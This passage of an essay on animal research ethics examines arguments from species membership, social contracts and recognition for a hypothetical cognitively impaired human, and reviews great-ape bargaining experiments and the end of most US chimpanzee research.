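- understand and accept obligations, such as keeping an agreement.

Rights protect the parties while they negotiate, because nobody can override a right without its owner's consent. Scruton thinks the benefits of this status make no sense without its burdens. If another species turned out to meet the conditions, we would have to give its members rights and also hold them to duties.

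The human C cannot carry those burdens. In the second article, Scruton answers the psychologist Richard Ryder, who had raised this objection about infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Scruton says we extend to them the "shield" that we extend to one another because they belong to our kind, whose members grow into full members of the moral community. But C will not grow into a full member. The pamphlet's wording fits C better, because it refers to a kind whose *normal* instances are moral beings.

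Either wording is hard to reconcile with the first article, where Scruton wrote that our privileges come from our nature as moral beings and denied that they come from belonging to the human species. C is not a moral being in his sense, so if C has these privileges, they must come from C's connection to people who are.

In the pamphlet, Scruton also gives reasons for protecting C that are unrelated to negotiation. He thinks a virtuous person recoils from treating any human being as disposable, and looks for signs of personality wherever a human eye seems to meet their own. He connects this with *piety*, meaning humility towards a world we did not make. These may be good reasons, but they show that he could not use negotiation to extend protection from negotiators to all humans. The protection is also incomplete. He points out that we often bypass the consent of people with severe disabilities,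 and he thinks that killing someone with almost no mental life may strike us as excusable, though the law may call it murder.

Scruton thinks animals have no rights, but he still limits what scientists may do to them. Researchers must keep the animals' suffering to a minimum and give them lives worth living, and the long-term benefits of research to humans and animals combined must outweigh the harm it does. He would also forbid some procedures whatever the benefit. Operations that destroy a higher mammal's ability to move, perceive or understand are so distressing to watch, he says, that only a callous person could carry them out, and nobody ought to do what only a callous person can do. The experiment on C does more harm than good, so a practice made up of such experiments would fail his test of benefit against harm even if every C were a mouse.

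### Wiggins's reply

The Oxford philosopher David Wiggins (1996) replied to Scruton in the same newspaper that October, in *From piety to a cosmic order*. He was more sympathetic than Scruton's other critics and agreed that rights presuppose a community of persons who owe things to one another, including "a duty to negotiate conflicts of interest". To show what full membership would mean for an animal, he described a fifteenth-century painting by Sassetta in the National Gallery in London. In the legend it depicts, a wolf terrorises the town of Gubbio until St Francis arranges an agreement, ratified before a notary, under which the townspeople feed the wolf and the wolf leaves them alone. Wiggins called the legend charming but unbelievable.

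He then says that if we extend the shield to people with severe disabilities, they are members. A being that cannot negotiate can therefore belong to the community because those who can negotiate have included it. The idea of negotiation then does not determine where they must stop including others. Wiggins allows that Buddhists or vegans might propose a community of all sentient beings, and says that nobody can disprove such a proposal. He doubts only that it will prevail without new ethical ideas to support it.

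Wiggins also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. "Human values" can mean values that make sense on a human scale or values that serve human interests. People admire a wilderness or the northern sky without expecting to get anything from it. Similarly, someone can accept that humans created ethics to live together and still deny that ethics concerns only what is good for humans.

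### Why critics call the appeal to kinds arbitrary

Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, pigs, and people*, argues that no appeal to rationality can answer the species overlap argument. Bauer and Svolba report that he finds the reasoning behind the argument from kinds "perfectly preposterous" in most other contexts. Nobis (2004), in *Carl Cohen's 'Kind' Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights*, gives examples of such contexts. If individuals had whatever status was normal for their group, a student who failed every test would pass the course if the rest of the class was passing, and a person visiting a prison would be a convicted criminal.

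Nobis also argues that Cohen's strategy implies that animals have rights and that humans do not. It could have both implications because every individual belongs to many kinds. A mouse is sentient, and some sentient beings can make moral judgements, so perhaps the mouse has rights. Humans are animals, and most animals cannot make moral judgements, so perhaps humans have no rights. Cohen would reject both arguments, but he needs a reason to think that species is the relevant kind.

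One possible reason is convenience. *Objections to the Marginal Case Argument*, a 2012 post by the animal research advocacy group Speaking of Research, points out that a driver has no time to assess the minds of a child and a squirrel in the road, and so has to go by what is normal for each species. Researchers, however, choose their subjects in advance and can find out a good deal about them.

The post also describes an ape who speaks fluent English and asks to be treated as an equal, and says it would be hard to refuse. On this view, abilities could raise an individual's status above that of its kind but never lower it below. The rule is consistent and generous, but it doesn't explain why belonging to a kind should protect C. The post's other reasons are that harming impaired people would distress others, that a cure may arrive, and that such patients differ too much from one another for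 a well-controlled study. Only the possibility of a cure concerns C's own good, and the objection about study design would disappear if scientists found a uniform group.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, Russell DiSilvestro argues that every human being has a second-order capacity, the capacity to acquire the capacity to reason. On his view, a future cure might enable C to reason, and C would still be the same individual, but a mouse made rational by the same treatment would no longer be that mouse. The encyclopedia objects that his argument assumes nothing can change its natural kind and remain the same individual, which may be as controversial as his conclusion.

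### The appeal to misfortune

Some defenders of the argument from kinds try to explain why the human kind matters by pointing out that C has been unlucky. Neither C nor the mouse will ever be able to reason, but most people would call this a misfortune only for C. Bauer and Svolba suggest that this is because C could have developed differently and is much worse off for not having done so, whereas the mouse could never have become a rational being. We might therefore adopt the principle that anyone who lacks reason through misfortune has the same rights as rational beings.

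Bauer and Svolba think this is partly right, but that it only replaces the question of why being human should give C rights with the question of why being unlucky should. Misfortune does not make the experiment hurt C more than it would hurt an animal with the same capacities. We also do not usually think that bad luck alone gives a person a higher moral status.

A defender can answer that using C would exploit C's bad luck, whereas using a mouse exploits nobody's. Bauer and Svolba call this the Exploitation Principle: it is wrong to use someone in a way that would have been wrong if they had not suffered a misfortune. They reply by imagining a person who agrees that it is a tragedy when someone never develops reason, but suggests making the best of it by testing drugs on them. Most of us find the suggestion abominable. Since this person already admits the misfortune, their mistake is to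 overlook C's rights, which the Exploitation Principle assumes but does not explain.

### Seeing oneself in C

Bauer and Svolba's own solution returns to the veil of ignorance. They think self-interested people choosing rules behind the veil would give rights to everyone in whom they could recognise themselves, and that there are two ways of doing this.

*Imaginative recognition* means picturing oneself living another's life. I can imagine being a pharaoh who worries about the flooding of the Nile, even if I get the details wrong. According to Bauer and Svolba, I cannot imagine being a cat in this way, because I think in language and can step back from my desires and ask whether to act on them. I cannot set these abilities aside, so what I imagine is a rational mind in a cat's body. I can easily imagine being an intelligent Martian, so the obstacle is not the cat's species.

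*Counterfactual recognition* does not require such a picture. The pharaoh can look at a slave and think that he too would have been a slave if he had been born into another family. I cannot imagine C's life from the inside any better than a cat's. But I can see that a car crash or a small difference in my chromosomes could have left me without reason, while no small difference would have made me a cat.

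| Being | Can I imagine living its life? | Could things have gone slightly differently and made me one? | Rights behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharaoh | Yes | No need to ask | Yes |
| An intelligent Martian | Yes | No | Yes |
| The human C | No | Yes | Yes |
| A cat or a mouse | No | No | No |

Bauer and Svolba say that any animal with some degree of rational selfhood belongs within the scope of justice, so a chimpanzee's place depends on evidence about its mind. If chimpanzees have no rational selfhood, then as far as justice is concerned, A and B may use a chimpanzee but not a human being with the same capacities. But Bauer and Svolba also hold that morality is wider than justice, that suffering gives animals a claim on our moral concern, and that this alone is enough to condemn much of what we do to them. Their argument explains how C could have rights that a mouse lacks, but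 it doesn't justify hurting the mouse.

Unlike Narveson's appeal to the fear of becoming impaired, the argument can include someone whose impairment is lifelong, because I might have been *born* as C was. And because I could have been one of Norcross's green children, it protects even them, which Carruthers's argument from stability does not.

It is less clear that recognition gives C a right. People behind the veil who went by the average would still accept the experiment if the total benefit exceeded 4, the same threshold a utilitarian would use. Bauer and Svolba can protect C from experiments with larger benefits only if the people behind the veil are as cautious as Rawls's parties.

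A second difficulty concerns what recognition is for. Bauer and Svolba say that people choosing fair rules must take each person's perspective and work out what that person would accept. They exclude animals because we cannot do this for them, but they admit that we cannot do it for C either. I cannot learn what C would want just from knowing that I could have been C. I would have to work that out from C's behaviour and what I know about pain, and I could study a cat in the same way.

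### Could I have been C?

Some philosophers would deny that I could have been C. In their view I am essentially a person, and I exist only as long as there is psychological continuity between my earlier and later states. I was therefore never a fetus, and I will no longer exist if my body ends up in a permanent vegetative state. If I could never have been a human being who lacks reason, I need not worry behind the veil about turning out to be one.

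Without trying to refute this view, Bauer and Svolba reply that self-interested concern does not require identity. The organism that developed into me could have become a brain-dead infant, and the organism I leave behind could end up in a vegetative state. They think I am so closely related to both that I would reasonably want to protect them, whether or not either is me. In support, they cite Derek Parfit, who argued that identity is not what matters in survival.

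Parfit's view also counts against this reply, because he thought that what does matter is psychological connection, through such things as memory and intention. I have no such connection to an infant who might have developed in my place. The reply is more convincing about the future. In a 1970 paper, Williams imagined a man who is told that he will be tortured the next day, after losing all his memories. Most people would still be afraid. A person could likewise fear a painful experiment performed on them after a brain injury had destroyed their reason. But C was born without reason, and it is harder to fear for myself over what would have happened to someone else if I had never existed.

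The same reasoning might make fetuses members too. Bauer and Svolba accept that a fetus may fall within the scope of recognition, but deny that this settles the abortion question, because people behind the veil can also recognise themselves in women who want the choice.

They address their argument to philosophers who already accept a social contract and think that the self is essentially rational, and they defend neither assumption. The second causes them some trouble, because the more essential reason is to me, the harder it is to imagine being a cat, but also to believe that I could have been C.

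### Relationships and loyalty

Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, bases C's standing on social relationships rather than on C's capacities or a contract. In a 2005 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes a social relationship as "a place in a matrix of relationships embedded in social practices". The practices give each relationship its meaning and duties. A child is somebody's son or daughter, and strangers who share those practices have to respect that. The relationship need not be an active one between conscious individuals, so C could keep this place after every relative had died.

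According to the encyclopedia, Kittay fails to explain where the matrix ends or how it produces particular duties. Both gaps matter for animal experiments, because a laboratory mouse also has a place in human practices. People breed it, feed it and record its death. If these practices determine what its place means, the mouse is a research tool because we treat it as one. But by that reasoning, a society that treated disabled people as a burden would make them one, which Kittay would certainly reject. She therefore needs a standard for judging the practices, and a critic could apply it to laboratories too.

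Williams defended loyalty to our own species in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He claimed only that human beings matter more to us. He did not think the universe had a point of view from which they could matter more. He imagined benevolent and fair-minded aliens who take over the Earth and conclude that things would go better without human beings. Williams thought it would be appropriate to ask someone who agreed with the aliens and offered to help them, "Which side are you on?"

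Racists and nationalists have asked that question too, as Williams knew. He thought that preferring humans was different, partly because people actually give "he's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, whereas racists have usually felt the need to add something false about the people they despise. He may be right about how people talk, but that does not show that the preference is fair to those it leaves out. Williams would probably have replied that there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge whether it is fair.

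An appeal to loyalty can easily include the human C, because C is one of us and needs no ability to qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most philosophers who think this way don't use "human" as a strictly biological word. If half the population turned out to be made of silicon, but looked, behaved and felt as they do now, they would still be human in the sense that matters.

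But loyalty better explains why A and B should spare C than why they may injure the mouse. Siding with humans against invading aliens is self-defence, whereas the mouse is not attacking anyone. As with Brody's comparison to parents and children, a duty to help one's own family or species does not by itself include permission to harm others for its benefit.

### Fasel's rights for other species

Most people who have based rights on species membership have wanted to exclude animals, but Raffael Fasel, a lawyer at Cambridge, uses it to extend rights to some animals. In his book *More Equal Than Others* (2024), he contrasts two ways of assigning basic legal rights, which he traces to a dispute between two eighteenth-century French writers, Jean-Claude Delamétherie and Jean-Baptiste Salaville. What he calls the Meritocracy bases rights on individuals' capacities and interests, which can include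 animals but puts some humans' rights at risk. The Aristocracy gives equal rights to all humans and none to animals, although many animals have similar interests.

Fasel's own proposal, the Species Membership Approach, assigns rights to whole species. All humans keep equal rights, whatever their capacities, and members of other species can have rights too. In *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, Fasel (2026) describes it as a practical solution rather than a theoretical one. His 2025 blog post *More Equal Than Others*, which has the same title as the book, gives an example. A society might give chickens rights to life, bodily integrity and family life, but might leave out the right to family life for tigers because they are solitary.

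He suggests choosing species by merit and by feasibility. Octopuses do well on both counts, because they are sentient animals with complex interests and few humans have a stake in using them. Laboratory mice would probably have to wait because, although they are sentient too, many scientists, companies and patients depend on using them. If mice did get a right to bodily integrity, the experiment on C would violate it, though a court might still have to weigh that right against the interests of patients.

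The Canadian legal scholar Maneesha Deckha objects that Fasel has a "human-first mindset" that reinforces the privileges humans already have. Fasel replies that his general theory does not put humans first. He discusses how a legal system could temporarily give human rights priority, but denies that this makes the theory objectionably anthropocentric. He is right that nothing in the general theory ranks one species above another. But in the blog post he recommends the approach to sceptics partly because lawmakers can use it to let human interests override those of animals. Under that version, a mouse could have a right to bodily integrity and still lose it whenever an experiment promised to help patients, so Deckha's objection has some force against that version.

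In *Escaping Species Hierarchy*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, the political theorist Anne Phillips agrees that humans are equals simply because they belong to the same species. But she worries that giving different rights to different species will restore a hierarchy, with humans deciding who gets what. Fasel answers that tigers are no worse off for lacking a right they have no interest in. This answer works when a species lacks the interest, but not when lawmakers pass over a species because its rights would be inconvenient.

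Cochrane (2026), in *In defence of sentient rights*, has a more basic objection. He compares species to eye colour, as a biological category with no moral importance of its own, and would give equal basic rights to every being that can experience its life. The human C, the chimpanzee and the mouse would all have them. People who have permanently lost all consciousness would lose their rights, but Cochrane thinks there are very few of them, and he points to brain scans showing awareness in some patients whom doctors had diagnosed as permanently vegetative. He would still limit what others may do to people who are permanently unconscious, because of their families and wider social values, which is the kind of indirect protection that Singer and Frey gave C.

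Fasel thinks that people who fear for the status of human beings will not accept this. Cochrane would put an animal's interests before a human's when the animal's are weightier, and he counts that as a virtue of his theory. Their disagreement is therefore largely about what the public can be persuaded to support. Sutherland (2026), in *Legal Pragmatism for Animals*, a review of Fasel's book, points out that public attitudes change, and asks why protections for a whole group should last if people stop believing in them. A law can give C the same rights as everyone else, but it also depends on people believing that C should have them.

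### How people rank humans and animals

Psychologists have tried to find out why people put humans first. For *Humans First* (2022), Lucius Caviola and colleagues ran six studies with 2,217 participants in all. They described humans and animals with different levels of mental capacity and asked which should have priority. Most participants put the humans first even when the animals had equal or more advanced capacities.

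That held whether the researchers described the minds of particular individuals or what was typical of each species. The second result bears directly on Cohen's argument. If people protected C because humans are normally rational, their preference should have disappeared when the other species was normally just as rational, but for most of them it did not. Participants did give more weight to individuals with greater mental capacity, though they considered it more important for animals than for humans. Many also thought that members of any species should put their own kind first, a view close to Brody's and Williams's. Others seemed to believe that humans are simply worth more.

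Adults may have learned this preference. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) ran two studies with 622 participants altogether, some of them children aged five to nine and the rest adults. They asked whether to save humans or animals, varying the number of humans and the number of dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults chose one human over even 100 dogs or pigs. The children often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They cared less about pigs, but most still chose ten pigs over one person. The researchers concluded that the belief that humans matter far more than animals appears late in childhood and is probably learned from other people.

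These dilemmas are about whom to rescue, and someone who would save a child before 100 dogs has not thereby agreed to injure 100 dogs for the child's benefit. Still, the findings give some support to Carruthers's claim that a rule has to be one people can live with. If most adults favour a human being over an animal with an equal or better mind, they would probably resist a law that allowed experiments on both the human C and the chimpanzee. They might accept a law that protected both, since it would still protect everyone they already want to protect. The study of children also suggests that what people can live with depends partly on what they have been taught.

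The studies describe what people prefer, which doesn't show that the ranking is right. People have held unjust preferences just as firmly, including preferences for their own race. A defender of the ranking can reply that moral arguments must start from some convictions, and that a very widespread one deserves respect. But Cohen and Scruton offered reasons for the conviction, based on what humans can normally do, and most of Caviola's participants kept it when those reasons no longer applied. Stability would not always favour C either, because if later generations cared less about people like C, a rule that excluded them might be just as stable as the present one.

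## Whether apes could be members: from the Great Ape Project (1993) to the courts

If standing depends on the ability to negotiate, then an ape that could negotiate would have it, and researchers can try to find out whether any ape can. The best-known campaign on behalf of apes did not wait for the answer. Cavalieri and Singer (1993), in *The Great Ape Project*, brought together 34 contributors, among them the primatologist Jane Goodall and the biologist Richard Dawkins. All of them signed a declaration that chimpanzees (including bonobos), gorillas and orang-utans should join human beings in a "community of equals", whose members have three rights that courts can enforce:

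- **Life.** Nobody may kill a member except in strictly defined circumstances, such as self-defence.
- **Liberty.** Nobody may imprison a member without due legal process, and a member who cannot appeal in person may do so through an advocate.
- **Freedom from torture.** Torture includes deliberately causing severe pain "for an alleged benefit to others".

The third right rules out any experiment that causes severe pain, even one that might lead to a cure. The second rules out keeping apes in laboratories at all, so A and B could not experiment on C if C were a chimpanzee.

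The contributors based these demands on the apes' intelligence, their emotional and social lives, and their close kinship with us. They expected the objection that apes cannot defend their own claims, and replied that human guardians could do it for them, as guardians already do for young children and people with intellectual disabilities. In *The Meaning of the Great Ape Project* (2015), Cavalieri looked back on the campaign and rejected the idea that only those who can act morally are owed moral treatment. She argued that this idea confuses those who make morality possible with those whom it protects. Nussbaum made the same complaint about the social contract. The project therefore asked for apes to be members represented by others, without claiming that they could bargain for their own place.

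### Comparing apes with disabled people

One chapter of the book compares apes with humans who have profound intellectual disabilities. Christoph Anstötz, who wrote about special education in Germany, describes how schools in North Rhine-Westphalia began admitting such children at the end of the 1970s. Official guidelines noted that some pupils showed, as yet, no observable communication and no perceptible reaction to feelings or stimuli. Anstötz contrasts these descriptions with reports about apes. In one, a chimpanzee called Julia had to choose between two keys, one of which opened a box holding another key, which opened another box, and so on through five steps to a banana. She worked backwards from the banana and chose correctly. Anstötz concludes that chimpanzees and gorillas can do and feel everything that people with the most serious intellectual disabilities can, and much more.

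He objects that educators once justified equality by pointing to human reason and conscience, then appealed to species membership when they met pupils who seemed to have neither. He calls that answer psychologically strong but morally weak. He does not want to take anything away from these pupils.

The evidence for his comparison is uneven, though. He compares some of the most intensively trained apes with people whose teachers could barely communicate with them, and he admits that claims about these people's inner lives are largely speculation. Someone who shows no reaction may still feel a great deal. Reports about the apes also depend on their trainers. Francine Patterson, who taught signs to the gorilla Koko, acknowledged that conversations with gorillas often need special interpretation.

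Some scholars of disability object to the comparison between animals and disabled people itself. Andrews, Comstock and colleagues, in *Chimpanzee Rights*, quote Sunaura Taylor, who argues that much animal advocacy assumes that cognitive ability is what matters and then uses disabled people to make its case. She thinks that measuring anyone against the abilities of a typical human harms both disabled people and animals. The philosopher Alice Crary adds that talk of "higher" and "lower" animals has long helped people to subjugate others, so anyone who draws such parallels must be especially careful.

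One can argue for apes by describing apes, as Andrews and colleagues try to do, and so widen the category of persons without removing anybody from it. But comparing apes with humans is hard to avoid altogether. When someone defends experiments on apes by naming a thing apes cannot do, the obvious reply is that some humans cannot do it either. The reply depends only on such humans existing, not on scoring particular pupils against particular apes, as Anstötz did.

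### Offers and refusals

To negotiate, a being has to be able to make and refuse offers, respond in kind to good and bad treatment, and keep a commitment after it becomes inconvenient. If the agreement is to cover a whole community, the being also has to follow general rules. Psychologists have studied the first three abilities in chimpanzees and bonobos, usually with food.

Their main tool is the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a reward. If the other player, the responder, accepts, both get their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about the reward would accept any offer above zero. But in most human societies, responders often refuse offers below 20%, giving up their own share to punish a stingy offer, and proposers commonly offer 40 to 50%.

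In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (2007), Jensen, Call and Tomasello tested 11 chimpanzees in Leipzig. One chimpanzee, the proposer, chose between two trays of raisins by pulling one halfway to the cages. Another, the responder, could accept by pulling it the rest of the way or refuse by doing nothing for a minute. One tray always held 8 raisins for the proposer and 2 for the responder, while the split on the other varied.

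| The other tray | How often proposers chose 8/2 | How often responders refused 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 75% | 5% |
| 2/8 | 87% | 7% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 100% | 11% |
| 10/0 | 54% | 14% |

Human responders refuse an 8/2 split most often when the proposer could have offered an equal one. The chimpanzees hardly ever refused it, and the small differences between the games were not statistically significant. However, they refused 44% of the offers that gave them nothing.

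Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees are not sensitive to fairness. This insensitivity would not disqualify them under every theory of the social contract. Narveson's self-interested agents would also accept 2 raisins rather than none in a one-off game. But a responder who accepts every offer gives the proposer no reason to offer more, which is a difficulty for contractarians. Contractualists have a different difficulty, because Scanlon's parties must want terms that others could not reasonably reject, and the chimpanzees making the offers showed no sign of wanting that.

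The chimpanzees may also not have understood what refusing was for. Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game*, point out that the chimpanzees accepted 56% of the offers of nothing, and that sitting still in front of food is an unusual way to refuse. People also accepted most offers when other researchers made them wait a minute to refuse.

Proctor and colleagues replaced the trays with tokens and tested six chimpanzees in four pairs. The proposer chose between a token worth three pieces of banana to each player and one worth five to the proposer and one to the responder. It passed the token through the mesh to its partner, who could exchange it with the experimenter for the food. Proposers chose the equal token in 58 to 92% of trials when they needed the partner to return it, compared with 0 to 17% when the partner had no role. Preschool children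 playing for stickers changed their choices in the same direction.

No ape or child responder ever refused an offer. Proctor and colleagues suggest that the proposers may have anticipated refusal, and one responder spat water at her partner three times and hit the mesh twice. But only two of the four proposers chose the equal token significantly more often than chance. The other two may simply have stopped preferring the selfish token when the task became more complicated.

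Bueno-Guerra, Völter and colleagues tried to distinguish kindness from strategy in their 2019 paper, *Bargaining in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*. Six chimpanzees, again in four pairs, played the ultimatum game and a *dictator game*, in which the partner cannot refuse. The researchers cut the wait for a refusal to 15 seconds. Proposers gave their partners more than they had sent to an empty cage, particularly when they lost nothing by it, so they were not wholly selfish. But responders again accepted every offer above zero, and proposers became less generous over time, whereas proposers trying to avoid refusals would have become more generous.

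These responders had nothing to gain by refusing. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) changed that in *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*. Six chimpanzees and three bonobos took part in the final test. In half the trials, the proposer could either keep 5 pieces of food and give 1, or give each player 3. In some sessions, the responder could turn the offer down and take 2 pieces from a separate compartment, leaving the proposer with nothing. Those 2 pieces were what Gauthier called a no-agreement payoff, and they were better than the selfish offer but worse than the fair one.

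Both species now refused. Responders took the alternative more often after a selfish choice, and proposers made selfish choices less often when the responder had an alternative. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano think the proposers were probably reacting to earlier refusals rather than predicting the next one. Even so, this is recognisably bargaining, because the apes adjusted their offers to what the other side could get elsewhere. That is most of what Gauthier's formula requires. A laboratory chimpanzee could use this ability only if it had somewhere else to go, and the people making the offer control whether it can leave.

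### Settling a conflict over food

An experiment by Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello (2009) comes closer to the idea that ethics settles conflicts of interest. According to Cognition and Culture's *Simian Oeconomicus II*, two chimpanzees had to pull the same tray to get any food. They could choose a tray that split the food equally, for example 5 and 5, or one that split it unequally, for example 10 and 1. The dominant animal preferred the unequal tray. If each waited at a different tray, neither ate.

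The pairs cooperated in 78 to 94% of trials, and the subordinate got the equal split in 22 to 56%, depending on the conditions. It did so by holding out, and some pairs stood at different trays for up to three minutes. So chimpanzees can resolve a conflict of interest without fighting, and the weaker party can sometimes win.

The chimpanzees settled each trial without any clear communication. The researchers expected a chimpanzee stuck at the wrong tray to beckon or protest to its partner, but never saw one do so. The dominant animals did not become fairer as the experiment went on. The chimpanzees therefore did something like accepting terms, but neither partner proposed any, and no settlement bound them in the next trial.

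### Reciprocity and commitment

The evidence on reciprocity has changed in recent years. Bueno-Guerra and colleagues had their chimpanzees swap roles after every trial, so each could repay its partner at once, but found no sign that they did. Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023), in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, got a different result by changing what the ape believed about its partner. When chimpanzees and bonobos had reason to think another ape had given them food on purpose, they gave food back about as often as four-year-old children did. They were less likely than the children to withhold food from a partner who had withheld it from them.

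The second finding matters to a contractarian. Narveson left animals out because an animal cannot make its own restraint depend on ours, and an agreement among selfish parties holds only if people who break it lose by doing so. These apes could repay a favour but were weaker at the part of reciprocity that deters cheating.

Chimpanzees also seem to be poor at sharing over time. Melis and colleagues (2016) gave pairs a task in which working together produced a reward for only one of them. Five-year-old children learned to take turns, but chimpanzees did not, and their cooperation tended to break down. Taking turns requires only the realisation that a partner who never gets anything will stop helping, not kindness. If chimpanzees cannot work that out with one familiar partner, they are unlikely to manage a social contract.

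Work on joint commitment is more favourable to the apes. People who have agreed to do something together usually signal before they begin and take their leave before they stop, because walking off without a word would be rude. Raphaela Heesen and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, looked for this in more than 1,200 bouts of play and grooming. Bonobos exchanged looks or signals before 90% of them and chimpanzees before 69%, and both species usually did so again before parting. The apes may therefore have some sense of acting together. These signals don't show that an ape feels bound to finish, because signalling before play requires no sacrifice, and a commitment is only worth having if the other party will keep it even when that requires some sacrifice.

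All of these studies used small samples, and many tested the same few groups of captive apes. The results also depend on the apparatus. Chimpanzees rarely refused an offer of food when refusing meant sitting still, but did so more often when it meant opening another door to get different food. A failure in one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence that apes lack an ability, while a success is stronger evidence that they have it. On present evidence, chimpanzees and bonobos can turn down a bad offer, respond to a partner's bargaining power and return a favour, but nobody has shown them agreeing to terms for the future and keeping to them.

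### Why Carruthers thinks apes fall short

This would do little to persuade Carruthers. In *Animals and Rational Agency*, another chapter of his 1992 book, he argues that the contract is hypothetical, so a being can have standing without being able to strike a bargain or even keep a promise. He imagines solitary Martians with advanced technology and no means of communicating. We could not make an agreement with them, but he thinks they would have full standing because they have all the mental abilities needed to appreciate a justification if we could somehow convey it. He asks whether it makes sense to justify our conduct to an ape.

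He grants that chimpanzees probably have beliefs about what others believe. He cites reports of deception. In one, a female who knew where food was buried set off in the opposite direction and began to dig. When a larger male pushed her aside to dig there himself, she ran back to where the food was and ate it.

He denies that they can plan for the long term or have any idea of a general rule. A squirrel that buries nuts is not planning, because captive red squirrels go through the same motions on a solid floor. He asks why dogs, if they understand why they bury bones, never lay out food as bait for a cat. Trainers had taught chimpanzees many signs, but no chimpanzee had mastered tense, "if ... then", or any way to express a rule for everyone. Without those, he argues, a chimpanzee cannot ask what would follow if a community adopted one rule rather than another.

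The first denial has become harder to defend since he wrote. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orang-utans would pick out a suitable tool, carry it to their sleeping quarters and bring it back as much as 14 hours later to get a reward. This falls short of planning a life, but it is hard to explain as a fixed routine like the squirrel's.

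The second denial stands, because the bargaining experiments put two animals in front of food and do not test whether an ape can think about a rule as such. It is not obvious how to test this without language. Carruthers treats the lack of evidence as good reason to conclude that apes do not have this ability. That is fair if the ability would show in how they live, but less so if it would show only in speech.

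His standard is awkward for anyone who quotes him to defend the slogan that ethics is for negotiators. On his account, an ape could bargain skilfully over raisins and still have no standing, and a Martian who had never met anyone would have full standing.

### Saying no to an experiment

An ape that cannot agree to the terms of a community may still be able to refuse a needle. Research ethics already makes a similar distinction for children, who cannot give legal consent. Investigators often ask for their *assent*, meaning agreement at the level they can manage, and take their *dissent* seriously. The Mental Capacity Act's rule about signs of resistance rests on the same idea.

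In *Can a Chimp Say "No"?* (2014), Andrew Fenton applies these ideas from research on children to chimpanzees. He argues that a chimpanzee that keeps moving away, struggles, or will not come to the front of the cage is dissenting, and that scientists should give this dissent moral weight rather than treat it merely as a practical nuisance. In *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?* (2015), Holly Kantin and David Wendler distinguish two reasons for doing so. The first is welfare, since an animal that resists is probably frightened or in pain, and forcing it makes things worse. This reason applies to every laboratory animal, including mice. The second is agency, since some beings direct their own lives to a degree that makes their choices worth respecting even when this does not improve their welfare. Kantin and Wendler think this second reason applies at least to chimpanzees,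 and that researchers should therefore ask for their assent where they can.

Refusing can be a form of negotiation. Keepers train some chimpanzees to present an arm for an injection in return for juice or fruit. If a chimpanzee can refuse without penalty, and the keeper then has to offer something better or give up, the two are in much the same position as the players in the experiment with the separate compartment. If the keeper uses a dart gun instead, the refusal has changed nothing, so the chimpanzee was never a party to a negotiation.

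Even when a keeper respects an ape's refusal, that refusal covers very little. A chimpanzee can object to the needle but not to hepatitis, because it does not know that the needle carries the virus or that it will be ill in a month. A person who consents to a trial agrees to what will happen later, while an animal can respond only to what it notices now. A and B could also get around C's dissent by giving C a sweet drink with a drug in it. Respect for dissent would therefore protect apes from being dragged and pinned down, but someone else would still decide whether the experiment was in their interests. The same is true of the human version of C, which is why the law on research with people who cannot consent requires more than checking for resistance.

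### How most research on chimpanzees ended

Several governments restricted experiments on great apes before philosophers or psychologists had settled whether apes can bargain. Britain stopped licensing such experiments as a matter of policy in 1997 and barred them by statute in 2013. New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act of 1999 allowed research on great apes only with a senior official's approval, and only for the good of the animal or its species. The Netherlands, Sweden and Austria introduced their own restrictions in the following decade, before the European Union adopted a general ban with exceptions in 2010.

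The United States held far more laboratory chimpanzees than any of these countries. In 2010 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether it still needed them. The institute's committee reported in December 2011, in *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research*, that most current biomedical use was unnecessary. It did not call for a ban. It proposed that the NIH should fund biomedical work on chimpanzees only if it met three conditions:

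1. No other suitable model is available, whether cells, another species or human volunteers.
2. Researchers could not ethically do the work on people.
3. Doing without chimpanzees would significantly slow or prevent progress against a life-threatening or debilitating condition.

For studies of behaviour and comparative genomics, the committee required that the research provide knowledge unobtainable by other means and use techniques that caused as little pain and distress as possible. It also required the animals to be *acquiescent*, which gave their dissent a place in American policy a few years before Kantin and Wendler wrote about it. In both kinds of research, the chimpanzees had to live in social groups and surroundings suited to their species, or in their natural habitat. The committee split evenly over whether developing a preventive hepatitis C vaccine still required chimpanzees.

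The NIH accepted the criteria at once and suspended new grants. In June 2013 it announced that it would retire most of its roughly 360 chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve. In 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service classed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so invasive research on them required a permit. Demand had disappeared once scientists had to explain why no alternative would work, and no laboratory had applied for a permit by November 2015, when the NIH gave up the reserve as well.

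None of the three biomedical conditions refers to a chimpanzee's ability to negotiate or gives it a right. The second rests on the assumption that some experiments may be done on a chimpanzee but not on a human being. A committee applying these criteria could in principle have approved the experiment on C if it would have prevented a deadly disease and there had been no other way to do so. The criteria put the burden of proof on the researcher and set it higher than for any other laboratory animal. The committee's reason was the chimpanzee's closeness to us. Cavalieri and Singer had already noted that this closeness makes apes both useful to science and hard to justify using.

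### Duties and rights in the New York courts

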